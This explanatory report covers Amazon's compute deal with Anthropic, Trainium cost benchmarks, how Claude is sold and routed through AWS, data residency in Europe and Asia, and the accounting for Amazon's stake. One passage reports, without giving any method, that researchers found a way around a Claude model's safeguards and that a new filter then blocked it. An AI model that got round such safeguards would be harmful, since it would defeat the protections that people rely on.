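Anthropic said in April that "significant" Trainium2 capacity would start up in the second quarter and Trainium3 capacity later in the year. Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle fit the Trainium2 schedule. The site grew by about 130,000 H100 equivalents between late March and October, and in June Epoch AI expected the increase to arrive on June 21. The increase amounts to nearly 200,000 Trainium2 chips and about 210 megawatts of total power.

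Most of the promised gigawatt, nearly 800 megawatts, would then have to come from other sites or from Trainium3. Chen and Patel wrote in October that Anthropic was serving customers on Trainium3, so some of that capacity has arrived, but the amount is not public. Anthropic was still paying a premium for short-term compute that autumn, so Amazon's deliveries had not ended the shortage. Amazon probably kept its promise for the second quarter, but with less than four weeks of the year left, nobody outside the companies can tell whether it will deliver the promised gigawatt.

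Electricity is likely to limit the later stages. Epoch AI expects the computing equipment at New Carlisle to reach 1,925 megawatts in early 2028, which would add about 1.2 gigawatts of total power. Amazon also announced in 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on another 2.4 gigawatts of data centers in northern Indiana. Even if Anthropic got all of this, it would have about 3.6 gigawatts, so Amazon would need more sites to supply 5 gigawatts.

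Memory is another constraint. Filling 5 gigawatts with Trainium3 would take about 490 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of the world's supply. Amazon listed "resource and supply volatility, including for memory chips" among its risks in the legal notice to its April announcement. Packaging capacity is also scarce. Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base, and Amazon depends heavily on TSMC for it, competing with Nvidia and others for space on the same production lines.

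Amazon's other plans will also compete with Anthropic's order for power, memory and packaging. Garman said AWS would install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to Haranas. At the power used per chip at Colossus 1, those GPUs would need about 2.7 gigawatts, and newer GPUs use more. Any Trainium3 chips that Amazon sells outside AWS will also need memory and packaging.

### Whether Trainium costs less

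Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that the company's AI chips offer "high performance at significantly lower cost", but he gave no figure. In November, Chen and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the best outside test, which compared Trainium3 with other chips on AgentX, a benchmark that replays real sessions with coding agents. They found that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other chip they tested except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin.

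The size of Trainium3's advantage depends on how quickly each user needs answers. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports both a 4% lead over the GB300 and a best case in which Trainium3 does 2.28 times as much work per dollar. The GB300 produced the first token of an answer sooner. That delay can add up for an agent, which makes many short requests in a row and waits for each one. However, Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 very competitive on total response time.

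This test is unusually relevant to Anthropic. The first data set came from 393 Claude Code sessions that users had shared, and the typical request had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). But the chips were running GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, and Claude may perform differently. Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results itself, and they are still a preview. The test covered only inference, so it doesn't show that Trainium is cheaper for training.

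Amazon's lead may not last long either. On the first day of its December conference, AWS began renting out Vera Rubin machines, which it says are two and a half times as fast as the GB300 at inference. Trainium4 is not due until the second half of 2027, so for at least six months Amazon's best widely available chip will compete with a newer Nvidia generation that already beats it on cost.

"Cost" in the benchmark means the estimated cost of owning and running the machines, not the price Anthropic pays. SemiAnalysis assumed $1.05 per Trainium3 chip, evidently per hour. At 690,000 chips per gigawatt, that comes to about $6.3 billion per gigawatt per year before any profit for Amazon. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum would cover about 1.7 gigawatts for ten years at that rate. The reported price of Anthropic's Google capacity, $8 billion per gigawatt per year, is about a quarter higher, so Amazon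 could charge less than Google and still make money, though whether it does depends on the contract.

### The risk of relying on one chip family

A ten-year commitment to AWS exposes Anthropic to mistakes in Amazon's chip designs. If Trainium4 is late or disappointing, Anthropic still has to meet its minimum commitment, perhaps by renting more of an older chip that costs more for the same work. Anthropic made the commitment before anyone outside Amazon could test Trainium4 or the chips that will follow it.

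Anthropic's main protection is that it also uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and its software can move work between them. A delay at Amazon would hurt Anthropic but would not stop it from serving customers or training models. This flexibility requires extra engineering, because code that runs well on Trainium needs substantial changes to run well on a TPU or GPU. Anthropic spends enough on computing to justify that work easily. At its third-quarter rate of spending, a 5% saving from better code would be worth about $2 billion a year.

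Anthropic is less well protected against a shortage that affects every supplier. TSMC manufactures the main processors for Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and all three need the same kind of memory. Forlini quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google has long trained its leading models on TPUs, and Amazon now has its own large model, Ergo, to run on Trainium.

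## How customers buy Claude through AWS

Some of the computing capacity that Anthropic rents from Amazon runs Claude for AWS customers. They can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operates, or, since May 2026, through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's developer service, which Anthropic operates itself. Most of the other differences between the two services result from who operates them.

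### How each service handles a request

Suppose an insurer's software uses Claude on Bedrock to summarize a claim. The software sends the claim to AWS with the insurer's AWS credentials. AWS checks the credentials in Identity and Access Management (IAM), its system of user accounts and permissions, to see whether the software may use Claude. AWS then runs the model within systems it controls and sends back the summary. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), model providers have no access to customers' content, so Anthropic never sees the claim. Legally, AWS is the "data processor", a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. The insurer accepts AWS's terms for the service and Anthropic's terms for the model, and AWS adds the usage to its monthly bill.

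On Claude Platform, the software uses the same AWS credentials, and IAM still controls who may send requests. But Anthropic's service receives the claim, runs the model and returns the summary, so the insurer has to trust a second company with its data. Anthropic is also the seller. Under the terms of AWS Marketplace's *Claude Platform* listing, the customer accepts Anthropic's license agreement and cannot get refunds. AWS collects the payment and keeps an audit log in its CloudTrail service.

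At launch, AWS (2026) told customers that Claude Platform processes their data "outside the AWS security boundary", while the Marketplace listing describes the service as running on AWS infrastructure. Both can be true if the boundary depends on who controls the machines rather than who owns the data center. The boundary affects how quickly a company can start using Claude. An insurer that has already approved AWS to handle its claims can probably use Bedrock with little extra review, but its lawyers would have to approve Anthropic before it used Claude Platform. AWS recommends Claude Platform only to customers without specific rules about where their data must stay.

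| | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | April 2023 in limited preview, September 2023 for all customers | May 11, 2026 |
| Operator and data processor | AWS | Anthropic |
| Terms | AWS's for the service, Anthropic's for the model | Anthropic's |
| Access control | AWS IAM | AWS IAM |
| Who sends the bill | AWS | AWS |
| Counts toward the customer's AWS commitment | Normally | Yes, in full |
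| New Claude features | Often later | Same day as Anthropic's direct service |
| Other companies' models | Yes | No |

### Features and release dates

Claude Platform on AWS opened on May 11 with Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, about three weeks after Anthropic corrected its April announcement to describe the platform as "coming soon". AWS was the first cloud company to offer it.

Claude Platform's main advantage is its features, which at launch included web search, a protected environment where Claude can run code, and "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. Customers also got the Claude Console, where developers write and test prompts. In *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic promises that every new feature and test version will arrive on the same day as on its direct service.

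Claude models reach Bedrock quickly, but features can take much longer. AWS had a preview of Claude Mythos on Bedrock by April 13, and on May 28 it added Claude Opus 4.8, then the most capable model Anthropic sold without restrictions. Claude Managed Agents, which runs long tasks for a customer, was in beta on Claude Platform on May 11 but did not reach Bedrock, even as a preview, until December 1. A company that only wants Claude to answer questions or write code loses little by using Bedrock, but one that builds its product around Anthropic's newest tools could wait more than half a year for them.

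### Prices and spending commitments

AWS bills Claude Platform in units of one cent, whichever model the customer uses. Anthropic calculates the price from the tokens used, and AWS converts it into units, so a request that costs $2.50 appears as 250 units. Customers who want their requests processed only in the United States pay 10% more. Customers can save up to 50% by sending non-urgent work in batches, and up to 90% on text the service has stored from an earlier request.

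The discount for stored text is especially valuable for coding agents, which repeatedly send the same files. The typical request in SemiAnalysis's Claude Code sessions had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that request would cost about 43 cents, or about 5 cents if the service had already stored all the input.

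Neither company announced a difference in token prices between Bedrock and Claude Platform at launch. But large customers often negotiate their own prices, and a Bedrock discount does not automatically carry over to Claude Platform. Anthropic advised these customers to speak to their account manager before switching, because it will not apply a discount to usage from before they accept a new offer. A company with a 15% discount on usage that costs $1 million a month at full price would pay an extra $150,000 for each month it used Claude Platform before accepting an offer with the same discount.

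Many large companies have promised AWS a minimum amount of spending, much as Anthropic has, in return for lower prices. Spending on Claude Platform through AWS counts in full toward that minimum. Suppose a retailer has promised AWS $50 million this year but is on course to use only $45 million. If it buys $5 million of Claude through AWS, it pays $50 million in total, compared with $55 million if it buys directly from Anthropic, because it owes AWS the full $50 million either way.

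In that example, Amazon has to provide services for the last $5 million, which it would otherwise have collected without providing anything. But a customer that uses its whole commitment is more likely to sign another, perhaps larger one.

### The results Amazon cites

When Amazon announced the deal in April, it gave two examples of companies using Claude on Bedrock. It said the ride-hailing company Lyft had cut the average time to resolve a customer service request by 87% with an assistant that answers common questions and passes harder ones to people. It also said the drug company Pfizer uses Claude to search the roughly 20,000 documents that each drug project produces, and that this saves its scientists 16,000 hours a year and reduces infrastructure costs by 55%.

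These are Amazon's claims about a product it sells, and it gave few details. The 87% figure is a cut in average time, which can fall sharply just because software answers the easy questions at once. It doesn't show whether harder cases go faster or whether customers are happier with the answers. Pfizer's 16,000 hours equal the work of about eight full-time employees, a useful saving but a small one for a company of its size. Amazon did not say what the 55% reduction was measured against.

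Amazon is also a large Claude customer. Its coding tool Kiro and its voice assistant Alexa both rely heavily on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026). A renegotiated contract will make Amazon pay by the token from 2027, which could raise its costs substantially, and in June Amazon was considering replacements, including OpenAI's models. Selling Claude to AWS customers could be harder if Amazon finds it too expensive for its own products, although Amazon may also have been seeking a stronger negotiating position.

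### Claude in customers' own data centers

AWS and Anthropic announced two additions on December 1, 2025, at AWS's annual re:Invent conference. One lets customers run Claude in their own data centers through AWS AI Factories, a service AWS introduced that month for governments and regulated industries.

The customer provides space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the equipment, which can include Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs or both, according to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026). Software reaches Claude through the same Bedrock interface as in the cloud, but the prompts and answers stay on machines inside the customer's building. AWS designed the hardware so that its staff cannot read this data, and neither AWS nor Anthropic may train models on it.

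Anthropic also needs protection, because AI Factories puts Claude's weights in buildings that Anthropic doesn't control. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying and without Anthropic's safeguards. Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. Protecting the weights is probably one reason AWS operates the machines itself instead of giving the customer a copy of the model.

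Customers can run Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models this way, along with Claude Code, Cowork and the Claude chatbot. Claude Fable is available in a limited number of regions. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the Turkish bank Akbank was already using the service for customer support and risk management. But Amazon listed Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among organizations "looking to bring" Claude into their own data centers, so Akbank may still have been preparing to use it.

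AWS had not published a price or a general availability date by December 3, according to KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026). The service will probably suit only large buyers. In the cloud, AWS can give idle chips to another customer, but an AI Factory serves one organization, or a group that it chooses, and its chips must still be paid for when they are idle. A bank that cannot legally send its records to an outside data center may accept a high price because it would otherwise have to do without Claude.

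### Claude Managed Agents on Bedrock

The other addition, Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, provides the software that an agent needs around the model. It tracks long tasks, calls tools, runs code and feeds the results back to Claude. Anthropic built the software and AWS operates it.

One use AWS suggests is collecting evidence for an audit. Claude would first plan which records it needs, then write a short program to find them. The program runs in the customer's own AWS account, and Claude reads the output and decides what to look for next. The customer can use IAM to limit which databases the agent may open in that session, and CloudTrail records what the agent did. These controls matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent with too much access can change or delete things.

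The preview covers 14 AWS regions in the Americas, Europe and Asia-Pacific, according to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Customers pay only for the Claude tokens and AWS resources that the agent uses, with no extra charge for the service. Since an agent may run the model hundreds of times for one task, AWS and Anthropic can both earn substantial revenue from usage alone.

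Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) describes a private test of self-hosted agents that the company had already begun on November 12. Customers in that test run the agents in their own cloud or data center, while AWS runs the agents for customers on Bedrock.

### How much Anthropic sells through cloud companies

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, as EconoTimes reported from the S-1. Anthropic's total revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Marketplace sales therefore grew from about $4.5 million in all of 2023 to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

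That $7.8 billion includes sales through Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's, and Amazon's share is not public. Nearly all of it is probably usage-based, since people usually buy Claude subscriptions directly from Anthropic. Kahn puts usage-based business sales at $13.1 billion for the half-year, so cloud companies may have handled about 60% of them. The 48% therefore understates how much Anthropic's sales to businesses depend on these sellers.

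### What Amazon keeps

The best public evidence on Amazon's cut comes from The Information. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* reports that, according to The Information's sources, Amazon received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon. Gross profit here is what remains of the customer's payment after Anthropic pays AWS for the computing used to run the model. A later article from The Information, quoted in Parekh's *AI*, also puts the share at half.

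Amazon's cut therefore depends on the cost of running Claude. The table shows how a $100 sale would divide under an equal split.

| Cost of running Claude | Gross profit | Amazon's cut | Left for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| $15 | $85 | $42.50 | $42.50 |

The $50 cost matches the gross margin of roughly 50% that Futurum Group reported in June, based on projections Anthropic had shown investors. The $15 cost matches the S-1, which shows that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, about 15% of the $16.3 billion it took in. If the split is still about equal, Amazon gains about as much as Anthropic from any reduction in the cost of running Claude.

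Anthropic's older forecasts suggest a smaller cut. It expected to pay cloud companies about $360 million in 2025, $1.9 billion in 2026 and $6.4 billion in 2027, or roughly a tenth of its total revenue. A tenth of its revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about $1.6 billion, or 21% of marketplace sales. But Anthropic made those forecasts before its revenue and margins rose so fast, and Google and Microsoft may charge less than Amazon. A fair estimate is that Amazon takes between a fifth and two fifths of each sale, on top of what AWS earns from the computing.

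### How Anthropic records these sales

In *Anthropic, First Read*, Collins (2026) noted from the S-1 that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue. Futurum Group reported that Anthropic records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. If a customer pays $100 and Amazon keeps $25, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $25 of expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of comparable sales, so it would report $75 of revenue and the same profit.

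Accounting rules allow a company to report the larger figure when it is the real seller and the other party only helps it reach the customer. Claude Platform clearly fits that description, since Anthropic sells and operates it. Bedrock fits less clearly because AWS runs the service, although Anthropic can argue that it is still the seller of Claude.

This is probably part of what OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained about in April. If the cloud companies kept between 21% and 42.5% of marketplace sales, counting only Anthropic's share would have reduced its revenue for the half-year by $1.6 billion to $3.3 billion, or 10% to 20%. That difference matters when comparing the two companies' revenue. It would have little effect on Anthropic's reported growth, since revenue rose fourteenfold over the year.

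### Whether the reach is worth the cost

Selling through AWS has helped Anthropic. More than 100,000 customers were using Claude on Bedrock by April 2026, and Anthropic did not have to negotiate a new contract, pass a new security review or set up billing with each of them. With about 5,300 employees, it could hardly have signed up that many customers as quickly by itself. Anthropic gains even when it keeps only half the gross profit on a sale it would otherwise have missed. Giving up the other half is a loss only when the customer would have bought Claude directly, as some of the largest customers probably would have.

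Depending on AWS to sell Claude carries a different risk, because Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both partners and competitors. Amazon sells its own models on Bedrock, and it added OpenAI's in a limited preview on April 28, eight days after the Anthropic deal (Quartz, 2026). AWS also put a managed agent service built with OpenAI into public preview about two months before Claude's. AI Factories also offers OpenAI's models, according to Boero (2026) in *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center*.

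A Bedrock customer unhappy with Claude's price can try another model without changing its supplier, security settings or billing arrangement. For simple requests, the switch may take an afternoon.

Claude Platform on AWS makes it harder for customers to leave Anthropic, because a customer that has built its product around Anthropic's skills, agents and console has much more to rewrite. Anthropic also deals with these customers directly, while AWS still handles the login and the bill. Amazon's cut of Claude Platform sales is not public. A smaller cut than on Bedrock would be reasonable, since Anthropic does more of the work, and would give Anthropic another reason to move customers to Claude Platform.

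Amazon also has good reasons to keep selling Claude well. It earns money from the computing, takes a large part of the profit on each sale, and owns a stake in Anthropic worth far more than either. Deliberately pushing customers toward a rival would cost it money on all three. The more realistic danger is that AWS will offer customers whichever model is cheapest or best that month.

Selling Claude on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry also protects Anthropic. In April, Anthropic called Claude "the only frontier AI model" available on the three largest clouds. OpenAI has since narrowed the gap by offering its leading models on both Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. They don't appear to be on Google's, so the claim probably still holds if it excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on any cloud. Being on all three clouds helps Anthropic negotiate with Amazon, because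 it can direct new customers elsewhere if Amazon asks for too much. It helps less with existing customers, who have their data on AWS and a minimum spend to meet there.

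## Running Claude in Europe and Asia

In April 2026, Amazon and Anthropic promised more inference capacity in Europe and Asia, but gave no sites, sizes or dates. By November, European customers could keep processing inside the EU for most Claude models, but not for Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. AWS had also begun to process some Claude requests entirely within South Korea or Singapore. The number of chips used for these options is not public.

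### Why location matters

Distance adds little delay compared with the seconds a language model usually takes to answer. AWS reports typical delays of 5 to 29 milliseconds between its Zurich region (a group of data centers in one area) and six regions in the EU. A round trip across the Atlantic takes about a tenth of a second. If an agent runs the model 200 times in a row, those trips add 20 seconds. At five seconds a run, the job would otherwise take nearly 17 minutes.

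As chips get faster, network delay over long distances will make up a larger share of response time. At the speed Amazon's Ergo model reaches on Trainium3SR, a coding agent's typical 444-token answer takes a fifth of a second, and serving it from across the Atlantic would make it 50% slower.

Local capacity matters more at busy times. When it is 9 a.m. in Frankfurt, it is 3 a.m. in Virginia, so AWS can send European requests to American chips that would otherwise be idle. Customers whose data must stay in Europe cannot use those chips and depend on machines that other Europeans are using during the same working day.

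Some customers also have rules about where their data may go. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows companies to send personal data abroad under certain conditions, so it does not necessarily rule out an American data center. But many banks, hospitals and public bodies set stricter limits in their policies and contracts. DORA, an EU law on technology risk in finance, requires banks' contracts to specify where suppliers process data. For important services, it also requires banks to have a plan for leaving the supplier.

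### How Bedrock routes a request

A customer's software sends each request to Bedrock in one region, called the source region. The name it uses for the model determines where AWS may process the request, as AWS's *Regional availability by models* explains:

| Routing choice | Where AWS processes the request | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single region | Only in the source region | Fewest chips and fewest models |
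| Geographic group, such as the EU | In any region of the group that offers the model | Fewer chips than worldwide routing, and a higher price for some models |
| Worldwide | In any commercial AWS region that offers the model | No control over the country |

The routing choice affects where data is processed much more than where it is stored. Stored data such as configurations stays in the source region, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference*, a copy of an AWS article. The request travels over AWS's network to the region that processes it, and the answer comes back encrypted.

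The EU group processes requests only in regions within the EU, according to another AWS article, which HKU SPACE republished as *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe*. British and Swiss customers can also use the group, but their requests then leave the UK or Switzerland.

AWS recommends single-region processing only to customers whose rules name a specific region. Its post *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), which appears under HKU SPACE's name, calls the EU group the simpler answer for customers who only need to stay "somewhere in the EU". Cross-region routing also tends to give customers newer models first.

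### Which models Europeans can use

AWS has eight ordinary regions in Europe: Frankfurt, Ireland, London, Milan, Paris, Spain, Stockholm and Zurich. At the start of November 2026, the choices for the main Claude models were the same in all eight, apart from single-region processing:

| Claude model | Single-region processing | EU group | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | London | Yes | Yes |
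| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Ireland, Stockholm | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | Ireland, London, Stockholm | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Haiku 4.5 | Ireland, Stockholm | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | London | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | None | No | Yes |

A customer in Frankfurt can call Fable 5.1, but AWS may process the request in the United States or anywhere else it runs the model. A list of regions where a model is "available" can mislead customers about where their requests are processed. AWS named Stockholm as one of the first two regions when it launched Fable 5 in June, but by November customers there could use it only through worldwide routing.

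Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* offers European customers "country-specific deployment options" through cloud companies. Bedrock has such options for some models in Sweden, Ireland and Britain, but for no current Claude model in Germany, France, Italy or Spain. In Switzerland, it has one only for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

### An example: a German bank

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants Claude to summarize loan applications and has a policy of keeping customer data in the EU. It can use Opus 5.5 on Bedrock with Frankfurt as the source region and the EU group for routing. AWS might process one application in Stockholm and the next in Paris, while the bank keeps its own records in Frankfurt. The bank can also set its AWS permissions to block requests for worldwide routing, in case a programmer chooses the wrong model name.

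The bank would have to give up Fable, partly because of the routing. Anthropic also requires Fable data to be kept for a limited time so that it can look for patterns of misuse, and AWS warned at the launch of Fable 5 that retained data leaves AWS's security boundary. EU-only routing would therefore not make Fable acceptable to a bank that has approved only AWS to hold its data.

If the bank's policy required processing in Germany, the bank could not use any current Claude model in AWS's ordinary cloud. It could use an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma 4, which AWS runs entirely in Frankfurt, or wait for Anthropic and AWS to offer Claude with processing only in Germany.

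The bank could also run Claude through AWS AI Factories, in its own building or in a facility shared with other banks. Customers can agree with AWS on the nationality and security clearance of the staff who run the equipment, according to *Claude on-premises* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. Fable may be unavailable there too.

### What European customers still lack

Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates itself, does not offer EU-only processing. The AWS user guide (2026) lists two choices for where requests are processed, the United States and worldwide, and a request that specifies neither defaults to worldwide. Each customer workspace belongs to one AWS region, but its requests may be processed elsewhere. AWS's compliance certifications do not cover the service.

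Anthropic had not added a European option to its direct service by late November. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists the same two choices for processing, and only the United States for storing a workspace's data. A European company that needs EU processing therefore has to use Claude through Bedrock or another cloud provider, and wait longer for some features.

Claude also appears to be missing from the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026. Amazon built it in Brandenburg, Germany, for customers who want more separation from the United States than an ordinary European region provides. Staff who live in the EU run it, and it keeps both customers' content and account information, such as users' roles and permissions, in the EU. In *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security, AWS's chief technologist for the service presents it as a way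 to comply with DORA and with NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law.

AWS's list of models by region includes Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite in the Sovereign Cloud but no Claude model. The list appears incomplete, because it also omits Gemma 4, which AWS has reportedly offered there since September (최, 2026, *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*). But *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, lists the planned additions as another Nova model and open-weight models from Mistral AI and OpenAI, so Claude does not seem to have been among the next models planned.

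The gap matters most to governments and companies that have decided an ordinary AWS region is not separate enough. The German bank accepts the ordinary EU regions, so the lack of EU-only Fable is probably a bigger problem for it.

### Asia

Asian customers have fewer choices if their data must stay in the country. These were the options on Bedrock at the start of November, leaving out models older than the 4.5 generation:

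| Country | Claude models that AWS can keep in the country |
|---|---|
| Japan | Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and several older models |
| India | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 |
| South Korea | Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
| Singapore | Sonnet 5 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Taiwan, Thailand | None |

*Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur* (Blanco, 2026) dates the Korean and Singaporean options to September 29. They are the clearest expansion of Asian processing since April and fit the promise in the deal, though AWS might have added them anyway to win customers with strict data rules.

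Europe has an advantage because one EU-wide policy can cover machines in several countries. A Korean bank that wants domestic processing depends on the machines AWS has installed around Seoul. As in Europe, Fable and Mythos are available only through worldwide routing.

### Data centers in Europe and Asia

The European project most clearly tied to Anthropic is 133 megawatts of capacity in Norway, separate from the Amazon deal. That is about a tenth of the estimated total power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, so the site could in principle serve customers subject to European data rules. It may equally well serve customers worldwide or help train models.

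Anthropic's foreign partners are also building in the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years with the British company for capacity in West Virginia. Theseus Infrastructure, a venture with Australia's Macquarie and Singapore's state investor GIC, will lease data centers to Anthropic, starting in the United States, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic brings in Macquarie, GIC to fund new data centres*. Anthropic (2025) named Texas and New York as the first locations for its project with Fluidstack.

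Amazon has large plans in Europe that are not commitments to Anthropic. It is putting €7.8 billion into the Sovereign Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*, and plans to extend it with smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. That spending does not add to Claude's European capacity as long as the Sovereign Cloud has no Claude models.

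Amazon could still keep its April promise of a "meaningful expansion" without building a new site. Inference needs far fewer chips in one place than a large training run, so AWS can install Trainium racks in buildings it already has in Frankfurt or Tokyo. Customers would notice fewer delays and higher limits, but outsiders would find it hard to measure the expansion. Amazon could also keep the promise with a small share of the 5 gigawatts.

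### Dependence on American companies

European customers learned in June that they could lose access to a model quickly. The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and access stopped on June 12. According to Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026), Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The headline on Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the halt a "wake-up call".

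Processing in Europe would not have helped, because the order applied to the model regardless of where the chips were. The German bank could still have lost access to a model for almost three weeks, even with a contract, an EU-only route and spare machines in Stockholm.

Customers also worry that the US government could obtain their data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Both AWS and Anthropic are US companies, so choosing an AWS region in Frankfurt or Stockholm does not remove this risk.

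The companies' main reply is about control over data. Anthropic points to regional processing through cloud companies, its support for GDPR compliance, and the European Parliament's use of Claude on Bedrock to make 2.1 million archive documents easier to use. AWS says its hardware design keeps its own staff from reading customers' data, which would leave it little readable content to hand over. But KIberblick found no independent test of AWS's claim, and notes that neither company's announcement of Claude on customers' premises addressed how the CLOUD Act would apply.

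AWS also says the Sovereign Cloud can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. This is a serious answer to the fear of being cut off, but it doesn't help Claude users until Claude is available there. Even then, Anthropic would decide which models to supply, and US export controls could restrict them.

KIberblick concludes that customers who must be able to continue without their supplier need open-weight models. The German bank could sensibly use Claude for its daily work and test an open-weight model on the same loan applications. The open-weight model might write worse summaries, but the bank could keep working through another halt like the one in June.

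## How the two companies account for Amazon's stake

On September 30, 2026, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, about thirteen times the $18 billion it had paid. Over the first nine months of the year, the rising value of that stake added more than $65 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit and $94.3 billion to Anthropic's losses. Neither amount involved any cash. Anthropic completed its share offering in November at $83 a share. At that price, all of Amazon's holdings in Anthropic are worth about $289 billion.

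### Two securities, two methods

At the end of September, Amazon held convertible notes and nonvoting preferred stock. Both are worth roughly as much as the underlying Anthropic shares, but accounting rules treat the notes as debt and the preferred stock as shares in a private company.

Every quarter, Amazon estimates the fair value of the notes, meaning the price it could get for them in an orderly sale. Nobody trades the notes, so the estimate takes judgment. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter lists the factors the company considers, including the notes' terms, recent sales of Anthropic stock, offerings it expects Anthropic to make, and a discount because the notes are hard to sell. Changes in the estimate go into "other comprehensive income", a separate record of certain unrealized gains and losses, so they affect Amazon's net worth but not its profit.

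Amazon values its Anthropic preferred stock at the last observable price, usually from a funding round, until a new price appears or the stock becomes impaired. It then records the whole change in profit at once. If notes convert into preferred stock, the gain built up outside profit also moves into profit.

Anthropic records the notes as a liability because it owes Amazon either shares or repayment on them. When Anthropic's shares rise in value, the amount it owes also rises, and it reports the increase as a loss. The preferred stock is part of Anthropic's equity, which it does not revalue.

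| | Amazon's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Notes rise in value | Gain outside profit | Loss |
| Preferred stock rises in value | Gain in profit, once there is a new price | No effect |
| Notes convert into stock | Earlier gain moves into profit | Liability becomes part of its capital |

Amazon's large reported profits therefore come mostly from its preferred stock in Anthropic, while Anthropic's large reported losses come mostly from the convertible notes. When the notes rise in value, Anthropic records a loss, but Amazon records no profit until they convert. A rise in the value of the preferred stock adds to Amazon's profit without causing a loss at Anthropic.

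### How the value grew in 2026

The first two rows of this table come from Amazon's first-quarter report, and the last from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Date | Notes | Preferred stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $45.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $60.6 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion | $74.2 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $146.2 billion | $92.5 billion | $238.7 billion |

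Of Amazon's $16.8 billion gain in the first quarter, $12.3 billion came from repricing its Anthropic preferred stock after the Series G funding round in February. The other $4.5 billion came from notes that converted to preferred stock. Based on the balances, notes that cost about $0.4 billion appear to have become stock worth about $4.9 billion.

The notes that did not convert gained only about $1.3 billion that quarter, or 3%. Amazon had probably allowed for the coming funding round when it valued the notes in December, since it may take expected offerings into account. It had to wait for the round itself before revaluing the preferred stock.

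Series H had an even larger effect in the second quarter. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on private investments over nine months, mostly from its Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg. About $50.5 billion of that falls in the second quarter, after subtracting $12.3 billion for the first and $39 million for the third. The notes rose by $104 billion between the end of March and the end of September, none of which counted as profit.

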